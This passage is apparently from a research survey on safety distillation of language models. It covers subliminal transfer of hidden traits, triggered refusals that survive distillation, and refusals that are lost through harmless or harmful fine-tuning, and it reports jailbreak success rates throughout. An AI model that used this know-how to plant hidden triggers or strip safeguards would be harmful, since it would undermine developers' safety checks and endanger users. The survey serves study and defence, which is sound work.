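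SafeSteer selects vocabulary entries instead of positions. Li and colleagues gave harmless instructions to the steered teacher, which refuses even these, and counted how often the steering made each token much more likely. They kept the 50 tokens with the highest counts and trained on only 100 harmful prompts. The average ASR over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but barely changed for Llama-3-8B (3.8% to 3.5%). With greedy decoding, average capability scores stayed within a point of the original for all four students. At temperature 1, however, Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

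Training on the wrong tokens can make a model much easier to jailbreak. When Li and colleagues selected tokens from the unsteered model's replies, the list for Llama-3-8B was mostly line breaks and similar formatting. Training on that list raised the model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

Wen and colleagues developed COPSD after an attempt at plain self-distillation failed. They gave one copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles both images and text, a set of written safety principles, then used reverse KL to train a second copy, the student, to match it. The proportion of safe replies on VLSBench, a test of risks in images, rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but the student's answers became short and formulaic. Judges found them more helpful than the original model's answers in only 25% of comparisons.

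The principles had already made the teacher terse and cautious, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL amplified this. Their remedy is to fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of the original model's ordinary answers and safe answers that stronger models wrote and the original model rewrote in its own style. A student trained with this teacher was still safe on VLSBench 98.8% of the time, and it won 81% of the helpfulness comparisons. Its score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, fell only from 74.8 to 72.7.

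On VLGuard, another safety test, however, COPSD's student gave safe replies less often than the terse student, 81.1% of the time compared with 91.7%. Both complied with about 95% of the harmless requests, so the terse student's short answers did not amount to over-refusal. Reinforcement learning with a reward for safety and helpfulness raised safety on VLGuard to 95.1%, but compliance with harmless requests fell to 51.8%.

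### Forward and reverse KL with everything else equal

OPSA's formal definition uses forward KL, but its main results use an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues compare forward KL, reverse KL and the mixture on Qwen3-0.6B, keeping the prompts, teacher, schedule and other settings the same.

| Loss | Average ASR | Average over-refusal | Combined safety score |
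|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8% | 10.3% | 88.8 |
| Reverse KL | 13.6% | 8.5% | 88.5 |
| Equal mixture | 15.4% | 6.4% | 88.2 |

Forward KL had the lowest attack success rate on all three safety tests and the highest over-refusal rate on both tests with harmless prompts. It may simply have made the student more likely to refuse in general. The combined scores are nearly identical, but Fu and colleagues prefer the mixture because users notice wrong refusals more than any other failure.

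The mixture of the two losses had a higher ASR and less over-refusal than either loss alone. This is odd, because one would expect its results to fall between theirs. With one training run per loss, gaps of 2 points could be due to chance.

Before training, this model fulfilled 83% of the requests in HarmBench, so the predictions from the gradients favour forward KL. Forward KL did do better, but by much less than the gradients alone might suggest. Reverse KL also taught the student to refuse nearly all of these requests, with a HarmBench ASR of 2.8% compared with 1.1% for forward KL. The original model already refused some harmful requests, which gave reverse KL something to strengthen, and tens of thousands of prompts may have been enough to make up for slow early progress.

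Other papers report conflicting results. Those in *EOPSA* favour forward KL, while those in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* favour reverse KL. Li and colleagues also replaced reverse KL with forward KL in SafeSteer, and the average score on mathematics and programming fell for all four students, including from 53.8 to 49.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that mode seeking, the behaviour associated with reverse KL, is better for learning to refuse, but they did not measure refusals in this comparison.

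This may not be a fair comparison of the two KL directions either, because SafeSteer's loss covers only 50 tokens. Its partial reverse KL is lowest when the student gives these tokens less probability than the teacher does. Partial forward KL, Σ p log(p/q) over the same tokens, keeps falling as the student gives them more probability, until they have all of it. If Li and colleagues used this version, the damage to mathematics could come from excess probability on words such as "illegal" and "sorry" rather than from mode covering.

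Wen and colleagues added forward KL to reverse KL wherever their teacher was uncertain. The student kept most of its helpfulness but lost almost all of the safety gain. They suggest that forward KL makes the student exclude unsafe replies less strongly. The direction of the KL alone doesn't easily explain this, since both terms train the student to match the same cautious teacher, and OPSA's mixture made its students much safer.

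### Can a copy teach the model anything new?

An instructed copy has the same weights as the student, so it may only bring out abilities the model already has. The teacher flip rate supports this, because the student hardly learned to refuse when an instruction failed to make the teacher refuse. Li and colleagues also note that SafeSteer needs a model with some ability to refuse, so it would not suit one that has only been through pre-training.

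Yet a student can become safer than its teacher. Wu and colleagues tested their original models with the safety policy in the prompt, which is essentially how PolicyAlign's teacher works.

| Model | ASR, policy in prompt | ASR, distilled | XSTest, policy in prompt | XSTest, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2% | 4.7% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 7.0% | 85.2% | 88.8% |
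| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.5% | 3.0% | 82.4% | 90.4% |

The distilled students had a lower ASR than the instructed models and refused fewer harmless prompts. Most of the difference in ASR comes from adversarial requests. This may be because PolicyAlign trains on prompts where the policy has a large effect, and the student then applies what it learned to disguised requests on which the policy alone often fails. The copy only had to refuse reliably on the training prompts, not show the student how to handle every request. The objection therefore seems right about the kinds of behaviour a copy can teach, but not about how consistently the student will use them.

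Wen and colleagues also report that their student outperformed its teacher. But they tested the teacher without the safety principles it had during training, so its score probably understates what it could do.

How the developer brings out the existing ability also matters. In Li's tests, a short system prompt about safety barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's average ASR, leaving it at 4.5%, while adding the refusal direction reduced it to zero. The prompt only told the model to be safety-conscious and never produce harmful content, so a stricter instruction like OPSA's might have done better.

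If a model no longer refuses even under a strict instruction, the developer needs a different teacher. If a safe earlier version of the model exists, it can serve as the teacher, as in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*. COPSD takes some of its safe answers from stronger models, so its teacher can also learn things the original model lacked.

### When the teacher refuses everything

SafeSteer's teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. For example, when asked who Larry Page is, the steered Llama-3.2-3B declined to give guidance on illegal activities. Li and colleagues measured refusals on 805 ordinary, harmless instructions, mostly by searching for typical refusal phrases.

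| Model | Original | Steered teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 96.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 94.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The students did not become like their teacher, because they trained only on harmful prompts, where refusing is the right response. The loss never compared teacher and student on a harmless prompt. The original model could already distinguish most harmful requests from ordinary ones, so the student could learn to refuse more harmful requests without changing much on ordinary ones. Training was also light, with a single pass over 100 prompts and a loss on only 50 tokens.

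Ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal, though, because wrong refusals are more likely on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. PolicyAlign also trains only on harmful prompts, and its Qwen2.5-7B student did worse than the original model on the alarming but harmless prompts in XSTest. SafeSteer's students could have the same problem, and the 805 instructions might not reveal it because they contain few such prompts.

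## Unintended and hidden traits that pass to the student

SafeSteer's students did not pick up their teacher's over-refusal, but a student can pick up other traits from text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. If refusal behaviour can pass to a student this way, the student could gain or lose it without training on a harmful prompt.

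### Preferences in number sequences

In the original experiment, researchers tell the teacher model in its system prompt that it loves a particular animal, such as the owl. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything else. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, it names the teacher's favourite much more often than a control student trained on numbers from a copy that never had the prompt. Cloud and colleagues saw the same effect when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and with harmful tendencies as well as preferences.

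*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the general result with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 replies per teacher. It also covers other preferences. In one case, the student named the teacher's favourite politician in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers could barely do so, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

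In one of their side results, the original Qwen model and the control student both declined to name a favourite politician 20% to 25% of the time, while students of teachers with a favourite politician declined less often. Training on number sequences changed how often the students declined, but this is a mild kind of refusal, and they may have declined less simply because they had a favourite to name.

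The effect varies by model and trait. Training on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Gemma-3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none for any trait or task. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which tested eight new kinds of training text, a preference for whales passed through summaries almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. Demonstrations of the effect usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

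### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. A simplified version, similar to the derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), shows why the content of the training text may not matter.

Suppose a developer makes the teacher by changing the shared weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever inputs the distillation uses. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, one gradient step with learning rate η changes its weights by

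ηJᵀJΔ

Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it goes in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If Δ came from a small gradient step on some other task, it lowers that task's loss, and to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss either. The inputs enter only through J, so this holds even if they are random numbers.

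Replacing squared error with KL divergence puts another matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the product still cannot be negative. Forward and reverse KL give the same matrix when the two models are nearly identical, so the theorem gives no reason to expect either loss to block hidden traits better than the other.

The guarantee is also weak. It allows JΔ to be zero, in which case the student learns nothing. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step could go in any direction. The proof covers only one small step, while real training takes thousands.

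*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network for handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised an average of 55.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

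At 78% of training steps, the imitation gradient pointed slightly in the same direction as the gradient for recognising digits. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. But when Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from every update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, even though the student matched the extra outputs just as well. In this small network, a very weak but persistent alignment between the two gradients explains nearly all of the transfer.

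Whether a hidden trait passes to the student depends largely on which outputs the student has to match. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) also tests ordinary networks. The teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes. The student started from the weights the teacher had before it learned this error, and matched only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on none of the confusion. A small, simpler network passed on about 41% of it, and wider versions passed on less. If the weights behind a model's refusals have little effect on its harmless answers, matching those answers may not pass refusals to the student either.

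### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

The first explanation of how preferences pass between language models was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred when they left entangled tokens out of the training data. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. After "4, 1", for example, a cat-loving teacher's most likely next number might be 7, and an owl-loving teacher's might be 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) reports that leaving these positions out of the loss eliminated the effect.

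This finding shows where the signal is, but not how a few digits can make a model like owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that a system prompt such as "You love cats" works mainly by adding a single fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits the model writes. The easiest way for the student to reproduce those digits is to learn a similar vector, which makes it talk about cats too.

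Blank and colleagues tested this account in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. When they added the vector to a teacher without the system prompt, the preference did pass. In the student, cancelling the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the new preference. The account also predicts which traits will not transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the vector never made the original model express the preference, and those four preferences did not pass to the student.

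A trait's vector has different side effects on digits in different models, which would explain why traits mostly transfer only when teacher and student share a starting point. Adding a trait's vector to OLMo made the model worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

Whether a trait passes to the student also depends heavily on training settings. Nief's group found that a preference for cats passed best with LoRA adapters of rank 8 (the rank sets how much an adapter can change) and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Neither passed when training could change all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, one student named wolves in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

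Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank's group also saw no transfer of preferences when they updated all the weights. The results differ for Llama 3.1, where Blank's group found transfer and Nief's did not. Number sequences therefore look like an unreliable way for traits to spread. Distillation more often uses ordinary answers in natural language, which have more room to carry a trait.

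### Weakened refusals in harmless answers

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student becomes less safe if its teacher has weakened refusals but answers only harmless prompts. They altered two teachers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, along their refusal directions to five different degrees. Each altered version answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. They trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

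The transfer ratio compares the harm to the student with the harm to the teacher:

τ = (ASR of student − ASR of control student) / (ASR of altered teacher − ASR of original teacher)

A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's loss of safety reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. At the strongest alteration, the Qwen teacher's ASR rose from 4% to 92%. The student's ASR was 60%, compared with 6% for the control student, so the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 54/88, or 0.61.

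| Alteration | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| Second weakest | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Middle | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Second strongest | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama student stayed safe even when its teacher fulfilled 45% of harmful requests, and it didn't change much until the teacher fulfilled nearly all of them. König and colleagues suggest that the student's own safety training resists the teacher's influence up to a point, and that this resistance is weaker in Qwen.

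The ratios are rough, because each ASR comes from 100 test prompts and a single judge, GPT-4.1. At the weakest alteration, omitted from the table, Qwen's ratio is 1.00, but only because teacher and student each fulfilled one more request than their controls. The large effects are well outside the range of chance. The 95% confidence interval is 49.7% to 69.4% for the most affected Qwen student and 2.8% to 12.5% for the control. But at the strongest alteration, 19% of the Llama teacher's replies in the safety test were degenerate, which makes that row less reliable.

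It is less certain that the transfer was hidden. A teacher with weakened refusals may also give fewer warnings or agree more eagerly when it answers harmless questions, and a student could copy that tone. Filtering out repetitive and failed replies, as the researchers did, would not remove such cues. They suggest altering teachers in random directions to test whether the loss of safety depends on the refusal direction or would follow any disturbance. Either way, the result is worrying for developers, because a check of the training data for harmful content would have found none.

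### Test knowledge and triggered refusals

König's alteration affected the teacher on every prompt, but a refusal that depends on the prompt might pass to the student less easily. Mansurov and colleagues compared the triggered refusals described earlier with a broader trait, knowledge of a test. The students were trained on either number sequences or 3,000 everyday questions, and learned from either the teacher's text or its probabilities. None of the training material contained test questions or triggered refusals.

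Test knowledge passed to the students through most of these routes. On the science test GPQA, scores rose in 15 of 16 combinations of student and route. The average rose from 26.25% to between 28.15% and 31.06%, depending on the route. But the test has only 198 questions, so a typical gain of three points is six more right answers.

The best evidence comes from the smallest Qwen student's results on a second test, ARC-Challenge. This student scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher after learning from a teacher trained on similar questions than after learning by the same route from a teacher without that training. The difference was largest when the student learned from text made up only of numbers.

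That result doesn't fit the theorem, because this student is smaller than its teacher and so cannot share its starting weights. Training could also change all the students' weights, and Blank's and Nief's groups found no transfer of animal preferences under that condition. Test knowledge may transfer differently from preferences, or chance may explain part of the gains, since most results come from a single training run.

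Students learned triggered refusals almost only through the teacher's probabilities. The table shows how often each student refused prompts containing the trigger that transferred best.

| Student | Before | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers | Text, questions | Probabilities, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
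| Gemma, 4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The larger Gemma student refused 85.5% of these prompts after learning from probabilities and 1.5% after learning from text, even though the training prompts and replies were identical. In each family, the student that was the same size as its teacher learned the refusals better than the smaller student.

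Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much of the teacher's behaviour each trait changes. Training on a test shifts the teacher's predictions at many positions, so even unrelated text carries traces of it. A trigger changes almost nothing when it is absent from the prompt. The teacher's probabilities can still show a slight tendency to refuse questions that resemble triggered prompts, but this tendency would rarely appear in its sampled replies.

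*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) had already found that standard triggered behaviours do not reliably survive distillation on clean data. A trigger designed to survive distillation did, so distillation is not a dependable way to remove hidden behaviour. Mansurov's best-performing trigger follows that design.

Token probabilities also help explain why no student used the teacher's exact refusal sentence. With the trigger present, the teachers gave each token of the sentence a probability close to 1. For the student closest to its teacher, the average log-probability per token was −0.58, or a probability of about 56%. Over roughly 20 tokens, that gives about one chance in 100,000 of producing the whole sentence, even though the student had a strong tendency to refuse.

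Some students also made up reasons for refusing. With three of the triggers, 14 of 60 refusals by the larger Qwen student gave the trigger as the reason, for example by treating it as a typing error. The best-performing trigger left prompts ungrammatical, and students often responded that they did not understand the question. Tests with other ungrammatical prompts would show whether the students had learned to refuse that trigger specifically or garbled text in general.

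These experiments cannot show whether forward or reverse KL passes on more refusals, because the paper describes its loss for learning from probabilities as "a pure KL objective" and does not give the direction.

Ordinary refusals are also conditional, since a good teacher declines only harmful requests. Mansurov's results therefore suggest that a student will learn few refusals from a teacher's harmless text, while König's suggest that such text can pass on a general weakening of refusals. If both results hold more widely, distillation on harmless text would pass on a teacher's lack of safety more readily than its safety. No experiment has compared the two effects directly, and the two groups used different models and training methods.

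### Decision tendencies across model families

Subliminal learning through numbers usually requires the student to start as a copy of the teacher's original model. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that traits also passed between unrelated models when the training text was ordinary reasoning. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They then had both versions and the original model answer science and engineering questions. They kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and fine-tuned students from several model families on the answers.

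The students were tested on ManagerBench, where a model acting as a manager must choose between meeting its objective and avoiding a risk to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the risk. The students in the last two rows were trained on their own answers, which the teacher scored using reverse KL.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
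| The teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's text | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's text | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own text | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, own text | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

When trained on the teacher's text, the two Qwen students differed 88% as much as their teachers did, and the two Granite students 75% as much. When the students were trained on their own text, the differences were smaller but still statistically significant. Reverse KL on student text therefore does not prevent a student from picking up its teacher's tendencies, although Tang and Yen did not run the same test with forward KL. Transfer from a second teacher family, Mistral, was weaker and depended on the student.

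The students showed no consistent difference in how often they fulfilled plainly harmful requests. Their teachers hardly differed either, as the harm-accepting teacher fulfilled 5.5% of requests on HarmBench and the harm-avoiding one 5.0%. The comparison is therefore little help in judging whether refusals can pass from one model family to another.

Divergence tokens explain part of the transfer. They made up about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the difference between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6 points, and between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the difference much for Qwen, or at all for Granite.

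The effect persisted when another model rewrote the answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that with number sequences, even shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. A plausible reason is that reasoning in words carries cues that mean much the same to every model, while number sequences carry only patterns specific to the model that produced them.

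Tang and Yen also tried to remove the tendency with later safety training. The table compares how often students of the original teacher and students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm.

| Later training | Qwen, original / harm-accepting | Granite, original / harm-accepting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% / 31.0% | 44.7% / 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 3.1% / 3.5% | 7.6% / 4.1% |
| DPO on general safety data | 52.1% / 39.3% | 72.5% / 65.5% |
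| DPO on similar dilemmas | 54.0% / 38.9% | 62.6% / 55.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly erased the difference by making every student much worse. Their attack success rates on HarmBench also rose, from between 7% and 21% to at least 60%. Both forms of DPO made all the students more careful. For Granite, general DPO cut the difference from 16.6 points to 7.0, and the harm-accepting teacher's student then avoided harm more often than the original teacher's student had before DPO. For Qwen, general DPO cut the difference only from 14.6 points to 12.8, and DPO on similar dilemmas did not reduce it.

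## Whether inherited safety withstands later fine-tuning

Later training can remove traits a developer wants to keep as well as unwanted ones. Companies that download a small distilled model often fine-tune it on their own data, which may weaken or remove the refusals its developer tested before release.

### Why a safe model can fail after harmless training

A refusal test measures whether a model refuses, but not how small a change to its weights would make it comply. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on 256 examples, after which its attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI was 0%. They then trained all its weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, and its ASR rose to 85.7%. The ASR of a version trained on about 10,000 safety examples also started at 0%, and rose to 59.6%. Even when they picked the harmless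 examples that conflicted least with safety, the ASR rose above 50%.

This training was fairly destructive in general. The first model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. With LoRA, the MMLU score held steady and the ASR rose only to 24.5%. But even with LoRA, the ASR reached 58.8% after training on 5,000 harmless examples.

The fine-tuned models retained some of what they needed to refuse. Guo's group estimated how strongly each layer favoured refusing or complying at the start of a reply. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the network, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

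The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the last step, from recognising harm to refusing. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This result adds little support for their conclusion, because the model does almost nothing after the final layer except convert its activations into logits.

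Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account of why the damage can seem sudden. They assume that safety depends on a few directions in the space of weights, and that harmless fine-tuning initially moves the weights at right angles to them. As the weights change, so does the gradient, and it can start to point partly along the sensitive directions. Movement in those directions then grows with at least the square of training time t. Since the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, early in training it is at least proportional to

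λγ²t⁴

where λ measures how sharply safety falls along the sensitive directions and γ how strongly the gradient bends towards them. If the loss follows this bound, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The proof takes the bending as a condition, so it shows how a model could fail soon after passing a test, but not how often this happens.

### Safety pretraining

Safety pretraining changes the pre-training text instead of leaving refusals to post-training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used it in *Safety Pretraining* to build SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 to explain the risks. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles. They also inserted a special marker throughout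 harmful passages so the model would learn to tell harmful text from harmless text.

Maini's group measured how much each change helped by giving models with different pre-training the same instruction and safety training, then fine-tuning them on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Pre-training text | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Harmless documents only | 43.8% |
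| Plus rewritten harmful documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus educational articles | 20.0% |
| Plus markers in harmful passages | about 8% |

Removing all harmful text from the pre-training data made the model less safe than ordinary pre-training did. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without such text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they introduced the markers only during instruction training, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K was about 30%, so the timing seems to matter.

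In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the point in pre-training at which they started using safety material. With ordinary sampling, models were safest after fine-tuning on GSM8K if the safety material started at the beginning of pre-training or a fifth of the way through. Starting early did not reduce general ability.

### Passing durable safety to another model

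Repeating safety pretraining for every model takes a lot of compute. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether other models could acquire SafeLM's durable refusals through distillation. Their main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a conventionally pretrained model with the same size and tokenizer as SafeLM.

The student trained on-policy on prompts from SafeLM's special pre-training data. Reverse KL over the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position made up 70% of the total loss. The other 30% came from ordinary training on instructions and refusals, so the student did not depend on the teacher for all its safety.

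Shang and colleagues also trained one student with forward KL on text generated by SafeLM, and another with reverse KL on text the student itself generated. The second student had a different teacher, a SmolLM2 that had received only ordinary safety training. They then fine-tuned every model for one pass over GSM8K. The ASRs are averages over four tests, and ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

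| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student of SafeLM, own text, reverse KL | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student of SafeLM, teacher's text, forward KL | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student of the safety-trained SmolLM2, own text, reverse KL | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

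Before fine-tuning, all the models looked safe, and SafeLM's two students were almost indistinguishable. After fine-tuning, one student's attack success rate (ASR) was three times the other's.

Judging from the percentages, the four tests contain about 990 prompts. After fine-tuning, the most durable student gave harmful replies to 35 of them, while the three less durable SmolLM2 models each gave harmful replies to between 99 and 122. This gap is too large to come from the choice of test prompts, though the paper reports no repeated training runs. The differences among those three models are much less certain.

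SafeLM's own low ASR may partly reflect limited capability, since it scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its student whose safety best withstood fine-tuning was as capable as the model with ordinary safety training, so limited capability cannot explain that student's result. The student may also refuse more harmless requests, which Shang's group did not measure.

### What the results say about the loss

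These results don't establish that reverse KL makes inherited safety more durable, because the two students of SafeLM differ in both the divergence and the source of their text. Either could have caused the difference, or the student may have needed both.

Shang and colleagues credit the use of the student's own text, since on-policy training corrects the student's own mistakes. As evidence, they measured the probability of harmful words at points where the original SmolLM2 wrote them, and found that on-policy training lowered it far more than off-policy training did. But reverse KL could have a similar effect by itself, since it strongly suppresses such tokens. SafeLM and its on-policy student also both strongly suppressed the five words shown, so the contrast may be less clear than it looks.

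Reverse KL on student text is not enough for durability, because the student of the safety-trained SmolLM2 was trained this way and its ASR still rose to 15.82%. The teacher evidently matters too. However, SafeLM had seen the documents behind the training prompts during pre-training, while the other teacher had not, and this might partly explain why SafeLM was the better teacher. An experiment with prompts new to both teachers could test this.

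Separating the divergence from the text would take two more students of SafeLM.

| | Teacher's text | Student's text |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 15.47% | Not tested |
| Reverse KL | Not tested | 5.16% |

If forward KL on the student's text also gave an ASR of about 5%, the source of the text would explain the difference. If it gave about 15%, the direction of the KL would matter, and reverse KL on the teacher's text would show whether direction is enough by itself. All four students should train on the full vocabulary, because the student's 16 most likely tokens could exclude the first token of a refusal if the student rarely refuses. The experiment would also need several training runs per student and a test of over-refusal.

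### Students with a different tokenizer

Shang's group also used SafeLM to teach Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, which split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. For example, SafeLM has a single token for "ammonium", while the Llama models use two, "ammon" and "ium". After that word, a position-by-position comparison pairs the wrong tokens for the rest of the reply.

An older method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), compares positions anyway. At each one, it sorts both models' probabilities from highest to lowest and adds up the differences between probabilities of the same rank, ignoring which tokens they belong to. If the teacher opens with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, and the student does the reverse, both sorted lists are 90% and 10%, so the loss is zero. ULD could therefore entirely miss the difference between refusing and complying.

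General On-policy Logit Distillation (GOLD) groups tokens that cover the same text and multiplies the probabilities within each group, such as those of "ammon" and "ium". It then uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare tokens that exist in both vocabularies, and ULD for the rest.

| Student | Training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% |
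| Llama, 3B | SafeLM as teacher, ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% |
| Llama, 3B | SafeLM as teacher, GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama, 8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama, 8B | SafeLM as teacher, GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% |

GOLD made both students' safety more durable on average, but the gains were smaller than the SmolLM2 student's. The 8-billion-parameter student's gain depends almost entirely on TDC, a test that seems to have only 50 prompts. On TDC, this student's ASR after fine-tuning was 10% with GOLD and 28% with ordinary safety training. Without TDC, the averages are nearly equal, at 12.5% and 12.9%. The smaller student keeps more of its advantage when TDC is excluded, averaging 11.4% with GOLD and 15.7% with ordinary safety training.

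The smaller student's result suggests that some durability can pass to a student without reverse KL, since GOLD doesn't use it. The ordinary training on instructions and refusals also contributed to this student's durability. When the researchers removed that training, the increase in the student's ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K grew from 9.9 to 13.5 points.

### Harmful training data and images

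The advantage of distillation disappears when the later training data contain enough harmful examples. Shang and colleagues replaced part of GSM8K with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, then tested the models on 500 other harmful questions from the same collection. With no harmful examples in the training data, the SmolLM2 student's ASR was 21.4%, compared with 38.4% for the model given ordinary safety training. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the gap was smaller, with rates of 51.0% and 57.4%, and from a fifth upwards the two models were about equally unsafe. SafeLM's own ASR was much lower, at 23.2% with a fifth of the data harmful and 40.8% with two fifths, so distillation evidently passed on only part of whatever protects SafeLM.

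SafeLM reads only text, but it can also help a model that handles images. Shang's group combined SafeLM's guidance with safety training on images for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. After fine-tuning on science questions, this student's ASR on harmful prompts with images rose from 0% to 8.8%, compared with a rise from 0% to 33.3% for a model given only the safety training on images. The distilled student apparently also trained on general visual instructions that the other model did not see, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference.

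### Distillation and unlearning

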